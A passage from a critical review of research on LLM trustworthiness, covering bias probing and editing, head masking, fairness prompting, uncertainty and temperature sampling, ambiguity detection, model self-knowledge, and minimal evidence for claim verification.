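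Whether this information should count as bias is also debatable. A model has to encode that a biography is about a woman to continue it with "she". The probe shows that gender is easy to read from the representations, but not that the model associates women with nursing. Low compression doesn't guarantee fairness either. When the researchers trained the encoders to predict people's occupations, gender information fell sharply but some bias remained, which they suspect was in the classifier added on top.

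These findings weaken BiasEdit's claim to produce an "unbiased" model, though they don't affect its stereotype scores, which come from different models and a different measure. Xu and colleagues argue that a model stays inherently biased unless its parameters change, but several methods in the encoder study change parameters too, and the gender information remained. BiasEdit also alters only the last two of Llama 3's 32 blocks, the repeated units through which text passes. The first 30 are unchanged, so a probe there would find as much gender information as before.

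Xu and colleagues worked near the output because, although their tracing of GPT-2 linked bias most strongly to the lower layers, edits there did more harm to the model's language. A correction near the end may be enough for people who only read the output, but it gives weaker protection to a developer who trains the model further or uses its internal numbers for search. The team did not probe the edited models, so whether bias remains inside them is still an open question.

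Gupta and colleagues treat the gap between a model's outputs and its internals as a problem for trust testing in general. *UGID* (Ding, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that constrains the internal representations directly because of this gap.

### Switching off biased heads

If a few parts of a model cause most of its bias, switching them off would be simpler than editing weights. In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) looked for such parts among the attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others around it. The workshop published the paper two years later, in 2025, but its main experiments use BERT and GPT-2.

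The team measured bias with SEAT, a test of whether a model's representations of words such as "emotional" are closer to female or male words. A score of zero means no difference. For each attention head, they calculated how the SEAT score would change if the head contributed slightly less. In BERT-base, 45 of the 144 heads raised the score, most of them only a little.

Masking a head removes its contribution entirely. Masking the three most biased heads lowered the SEAT bias score from 1.35 to 1.21, with almost no harm to the model's language, while masking three random heads gave a score of 1.36. Masking all 45 did not lower the score further and did noticeable damage. The method therefore found heads that contribute to bias, but removing them eliminated only about a tenth of the measured bias.

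This test is partly circular, since Yang and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on SEAT and then used SEAT to check the result. They recognised the problem and repeated the check with a different measure. On that measure, masking all 45 heads weakened the model's association of women with the arts but strengthened its association of women with family, from 1.39 to 1.57. They also measured bias in LLaMA-2, a larger model from 2023, and found less in the chat version (0.18) than in the base version (0.27), but they did not try masking heads in either.

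Results on newer models are discouraging. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested a later method of the same kind on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models had to say, for example, whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it picked a group. Masking the selected heads did not reduce unfair answers in any valid run. In one invalid run, masking damaged the model and left 31% of its output impossible to classify, which made unfair answers appear to drop by 13 percentage points. Removing the prompt's instruction to play a prejudiced character had a far larger effect, cutting Qwen's rate of unfair answers from 97% to 18%.

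Alam used 60 questions to select the heads, while the original study used 2,516, so the smaller scale may explain part of the failure. The audit also did not test Yang and colleagues' own method of choosing heads. The audit does show that a lower bias score is weak evidence of success unless someone also checks that the model still writes sensibly.

### Asking for a fair answer

The easiest approach is to tell the model not to stereotype. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that this begins to work at about 22 billion parameters. They suggested that models of that size can follow instructions and have learned what stereotyping is.

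In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested moral self-correction on seven models with between 355 million and 70 billion parameters. The term "self-correction" is a little misleading, because these models got the instruction together with the question and answered once, whereas in self-refine, the jailbreak defence, a model rewrites its first answer. In one test, the models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about, for example, a chemist and a visitor, and only "they" and its forms counted as fair. In another, they answered questions such as which of two people had been unfaithful. The text didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was that nobody could tell.

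The instruction helped every model from 3.8 billion parameters upwards, so 22 billion is not a general minimum. It made the 1-billion model worse, and the two smallest models could not answer in the right format. Liu and colleagues credit safety training for the success at 3.8 billion, but that result comes from a single model, Microsoft's Phi-3. They had no version without safety training to compare it with, and its other training may have helped too. They also tested nothing between 1 and 3.8 billion, so the threshold could be lower than 3.8 billion.

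They then reversed the instruction and told the models to be biased. According to the abstract, models of every size did badly, but the detailed results are more varied. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models got worse on every task. Phi-3 got worse on questions about religion and physical appearance but better on pronouns, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 did the opposite. Safety training clearly did not teach the models to refuse such requests reliably. If a model becomes fairer only because it follows instructions, instructions can also make it less fair, which is consistent with the argument in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024).

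Later researchers have had more success by training models to revise their answers. In *Self-Debias* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 questions of the second kind from 91.1% to 97.4%, but the share of wrong answers that involved stereotyped reasoning fell only from 29% to 23%. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), Raj, Mansouri and colleagues adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Guided revision, with or without extra training, did better on average than eleven other debiasing methods. Instructions alone remain unreliable. No debiasing prompt tested in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) worked consistently across models.

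### Fairy tales and other languages

*Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (Chance, Yin and colleagues, 2023) swapped the genders of characters in fairy tales and asked models questions about the stories. The models did slightly worse on the altered versions, which suggests they had partly relied on stereotypes to follow the plot. Training on altered stories made them more robust.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues, whose study of ChatGPT appeared at the 2025 workshop, had examined the adjectives and pronouns GPT models chose and the topics of dialogues they wrote in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024). They found significant gender bias in every language they examined. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found gender stereotypes in four newer models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and the disparities were consistently larger in Persian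 than in English.

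## Do models know when they are wrong?

A model can be safe and fair and still give wrong answers. Researchers call output a hallucination when it is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Truthfulness was the largest subject at the 2025 workshop, and several papers were on how to tell a guess from a well-founded answer.

Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty from its internal probabilities, its own statements about how sure it is, or the spread of its answers. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each is well calibrated if about 80 are right and overconfident if only 55 are.

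A useful confidence measure has to be calibrated and also give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Researchers call the second property discrimination, in a sense unrelated to prejudice. A model that gave every answer 80% confidence, and was right 80% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't show which answers to distrust.

### One question at five temperatures

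A common way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times and see how much the answers differ. How much they can differ depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the model gives each possible next token a probability p, a temperature T changes it to:

p′_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and at 0.1 the model picks the first token practically every time. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, so rarer output appears more often.

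At a very low temperature, a model repeats its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that uncertainty estimates from repeated sampling should not work at all at such temperatures. At a high temperature, the answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty, according to *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026). The best temperature is in between, but it varies. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) found that for Falcon-40B it was 0.6 on trivia questions and 0.3 on mathematics problems. Searching for it again with every new model and subject takes a lot of computation.

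Their method avoids the search by using a different temperature for each answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives these answers:

| Temperature | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Canberra |
| 0.325 | Canberra |
| 0.55 | It is Canberra |
| 0.775 | Sydney |
| 1.0 | Canberra |

Another model groups the answers by meaning, which gives four for Canberra and one for Sydney. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the disagreement, where p is each group's share of the answers. Here it is 0.72 bits. Five matching answers would give 0 bits, and five different ones would give 2.32. The higher the entropy, the less trustworthy the model's answer.

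Cecere and colleagues used these five temperatures. Each question gets five answers, one at each temperature, so the temperatures are not chosen at random, despite the name "Monte Carlo."

The team tested four models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on questions about general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. They compared the method with the best fixed temperature for each model and question set, chosen with hindsight. The table gives the average shortfall from that ideal, in percent. The rows for separate methods are averages of the paper's detailed results.

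| Uncertainty measure | Five temperatures | One temperature that did well elsewhere | One random temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five measures | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Four based on differences between answers | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| P(True) | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

Unlike the other four measures, P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when judging whether a proposed answer is true. Mixing temperatures did worse than picking one at random for P(True), but it was clearly the better choice for the other four when nobody had tuned the temperature.

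Cecere and colleagues also overstate their results by claiming "statistical parity" with the ideal temperature. Their method scored lower in 55 of 68 comparisons, and for one model on biology questions P(True) fell from 0.62 to 0.44, worse than chance. Some shortfall is expected because the ideal temperature was picked using the test questions.

AUROC measures only discrimination, so the results don't show whether the confidence is calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) examines both. It reports that fixed temperatures chosen by rule of thumb give poor calibration, and argues for tuning a single temperature, a step Cecere and colleagues wanted to avoid.

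### Questions with more than one answer

Answers can also differ because the question has more than one meaning. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?" Dami Im sang a song of that name at Eurovision in 2016, and Simon & Garfunkel released the album *Sounds of Silence* in 1966. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) had already separated uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about what the question means. Asking the user what they meant helps only with the second kind.

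Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous works about as well as guessing. Shi and colleagues instead have the model read a relevant passage and list every plausible answer, and they repeat this several times. Two answers that recur across the lists suggest that the question is ambiguous, while many answers that appear only once suggest that the model doesn't know. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, makes the decision. Its inputs show whether the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, stays high when the rarer ones are left out.

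The team trained the forest from only six labelled questions. They gave the language model up to five as worked examples and another as the question to answer, then varied the selection and order to produce 720 training cases. Using 720 cases instead of 72 raised accuracy on one dataset from 53% to 65% without requiring more labelled questions.

These are the accuracies with Llama-2-70B, in percent. RoBERTa, in the last column, is a smaller language model trained on each full dataset.

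| Dataset | Asking the model yes or no | Entropy above a threshold | Random forest | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (general knowledge) | 50.8 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| PACIFIC (finance) | 53.6 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 73.3 |
| Abg-CoQA (stories) | 47.0 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for answers, since a simple entropy threshold already reaches about 60%. The forest adds two or three points on ASQA and PACIFIC, about as much as the results vary between runs, and nearly nine on Abg-CoQA. RoBERTa did better on every dataset but needed far more labelled data.

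False alarms are the main weakness. On ASQA the system wrongly flagged 25.4% of all questions as ambiguous. More than half of the questions there really are ambiguous, so this means that it flagged over half of the clear ones. (Shi and colleagues call 25.4% the false positive rate, which would normally be a share of the clear questions only.)

The system did even worse when it had to work from passages found by a search program, with accuracy falling from 64.6% to 58.6%. Judging by the published scores, calling every question ambiguous would have been right about 57% of the time. Shi and colleagues call the decline slight because they look at the F1 score, which doesn't count clear questions that the system correctly recognised.

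They also tested calibration. They sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

B_m is one bin, |B_m| is the number of predictions in it, and n is the total number of predictions. An error of zero is perfect. On ASQA the error was 10%, compared with at least 20% for every other method. On PACIFIC the advantage almost disappeared (8.7% against 9.2%).

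Later work suggests that ambiguity is a serious problem for uncertainty estimates in general. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that current methods do well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. Cecere and colleagues did not test ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately.

There may be a way to detect ambiguity with less computation. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) detected it from a few of a model's neurons, sometimes only one, before the model had written anything. They used probes, as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did for gender. So a model can encode that a question is ambiguous and still answer it with confidence. Shi and colleagues left the next step, asking the user a clarifying question, for later research. In *Demystifying Uncertainty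 in LLMs*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) have since argued for steering users towards useful clarifications, because remedies for hallucination without such interaction have only partly worked.

### Limits that models set for themselves

In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large have a stable view of what they can do. Each model wrote tasks close to its own limits, some that it considered feasible and some infeasible. Each infeasible task had a reason, such as missing context or malicious intent. Kale and Nadadur picked 400 feasible and 400 infeasible tasks, and the model that wrote them then had to attempt each one or declare it infeasible and say why.

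In the results, a model's two verdicts agreed in at most 80% of cases, a rate GPT-4o reached with an elaborate prompt and Mistral Large with a plain one. The verdicts disagreed in 20% to 30% of cases. The abstract reports nearly the opposite, that both models were unsure of what they could do in over 80% of cases.

Even that overstates how often the models gave inconsistent answers about feasibility, because the reasons had to match too. If a model wrote a task to be incoherent and later rejected it as illogical, this counted as a disagreement, although the model had labeled the task infeasible both times. The published scores imply that such cases make up over a third of the disagreements in both of the 80% results. On feasibility alone, the two models were consistent nearly 90% of the time.

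The experiment can't show whether the remaining inconsistency comes from a lack of self-knowledge or only from sensitivity to the prompt, because the models wrote the tasks at temperature 1 and attempted them at temperature 0, with different instructions. Wording had some effect, since the elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement from 77% to 80% and lowered Mistral Large's from 80% to 76%. A useful control would have been to present each finished task twice in different words and measure how often the verdict changed.

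Agreement doesn't prove self-knowledge either, because the test counted any attempt as a verdict of "feasible" without checking whether it succeeded. For example, Claude considered it feasible to write a 200-word story in which every third word is an adjective, every fourth has two syllables and no word appears twice, among other rules. If Claude later wrote a story that broke half of these rules, the test would still count that attempt as agreeing with its earlier verdict.

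Agreement was often low on tasks about context. For Mistral Large, it was 57% on these tasks, compared with 88% on tasks about ambiguity. Most models tended to attempt tasks that they themselves had written to lack context. Kale and Nadadur also report overconfidence scores, several at the maximum of 1, but their formula gives a 1 whenever all the errors go in one direction, even if there are few.

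Kale, in *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), continued the work with problems in science and mathematics. When the problems were slightly altered, the models' judgments of what they could solve were inconsistent over 45% of the time. Kale attributes this to memorised solutions that make the models seem more capable than they are. Ackerman (2026) doubts whether researchers should rely on what models write about themselves, since such statements may come from the training text. He instead studies what models do, using a method from animal research that lets the subject decline a trial when it is uncertain.

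### The smallest sufficient evidence

A person who can't rely on a model's confidence can check its sources, but a search may return dozens of sentences, many of them repetitive or irrelevant. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, look for the smallest group of sentences that fully supports a claim, with nothing redundant in it. (The workshop published the paper in 2025.)

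Take the invented claim "The library opened in 1911, was designed by Anna Berg and holds a million books", and five sentences:

1. The library opened in 1911.
2. Anna Berg designed the library.
3. The library holds a million books.
4. The library, designed by Anna Berg, opened in 1911.
5. The library stands on the main square.

Sentences 1, 2 and 3 together support the whole claim, and none of them is redundant. But sentences 3 and 4 support it with only two, so they are the minimal group. If another sentence also gave the number of books, there would be two minimal groups.

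Finding minimal evidence is closely related to set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given collection that together include every item on a list. Here the items are the facts in the claim, and each sentence is a set of facts. Li and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be rewritten as a search for minimal evidence, so the search is at least as hard. Set cover is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. Trying every group of sentences is also slow, because twenty sentences already form more than a million possible groups.

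Their method keeps the number down by starting with single sentences, which Google's PaLM 2 labels as giving full, partial or no support. If no single sentence gives full support, the method pairs those that give partial support, skips redundant pairs, and checks again. It stops at the smallest set size that gives full support. In the example, it would drop sentence 5, skip the pair of 1 and 4, and stop at the pair of 3 and 4.

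The team used 528 claims from WiCE, which is based on Wikipedia, and 268 from SciFact, which covers biomedicine. The table shows how often the chosen group exactly matched one chosen by human annotators, in percent:

| Dataset | Asking PaLM 2 for the group directly | Judging sentences one by one, then removing repeats | Minimal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 45.6 | 57.0 | 64.0 |
| SciFact | 24.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 |

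The gains of 18.4 and 34.8 percentage points in the abstract are relative to the direct prompt. The gains over the stronger alternative are 7.0 and 11.2 points. The method also missed more of the annotators' sentences than the direct prompt, which tended to select too many sentences.

The test rarely requires combining several sentences, which is the difficult part of the problem. In WiCE, the smallest human-chosen group averaged 1.31 sentences, so at least two-thirds of the claims needed only one. PaLM 2 was also weakest at recognising partial support. It identified only 4 of 42 such cases in a separate check on SciFact, and the method can't combine sentences that it has mislabelled.

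Li and colleagues say that the method takes too long in the worst case for a working product, and recommend using it to build datasets. The method also ignores evidence against a claim and can't verify that the supporting sentences are true.

### Planted falsehoods, negation and images

False information can also come from the user. *Battling Misinformation* (Sakib, Das and Ahmed, 2025) tested how often eight open models detected false statements in prompts written in a strongly confident, moderately confident or hesitant tone. Most models detected more of them when the tone was less confident, but Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 did the opposite. Overall, Llama 3.1 was good at detecting falsehoods and Falcon was comparatively bad. The models were most likely to miss falsehoods about obscure subjects.

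The eight models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters. Newer and larger models do well on a similar test. In *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which covers high-risk subjects, Qwen3 with 80 billion parameters averaged 94.7% and GPT-5 was consistently accurate. Qwen3's average excludes meaningless responses, so a user would see a somewhat lower rate.

Negation was another source of errors. Neeraj Varshney and colleagues tested Llama-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2 on four tasks involving negation, including answering multiple-choice questions and completing a text that starts from a false premise. All three models hallucinated considerably on every task. The models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

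Mirko Borszukovszki and colleagues gave three vision-language models corrupted pictures and asked how certain they were of their answers. As the corruption got worse, the models estimated their own uncertainty less accurately, and they were overconfident in most of the experiments.

Vipula Rawte and colleagues built ViBe, a collection of 3,782 flawed clips from ten text-to-video models. People sorted the flaws into five types, including vanishing subjects, missing elements and the wrong number of objects. The best automatic classifier had an accuracy of 0.345, compared with the 0.2 expected from random guessing if the five types were equally common.
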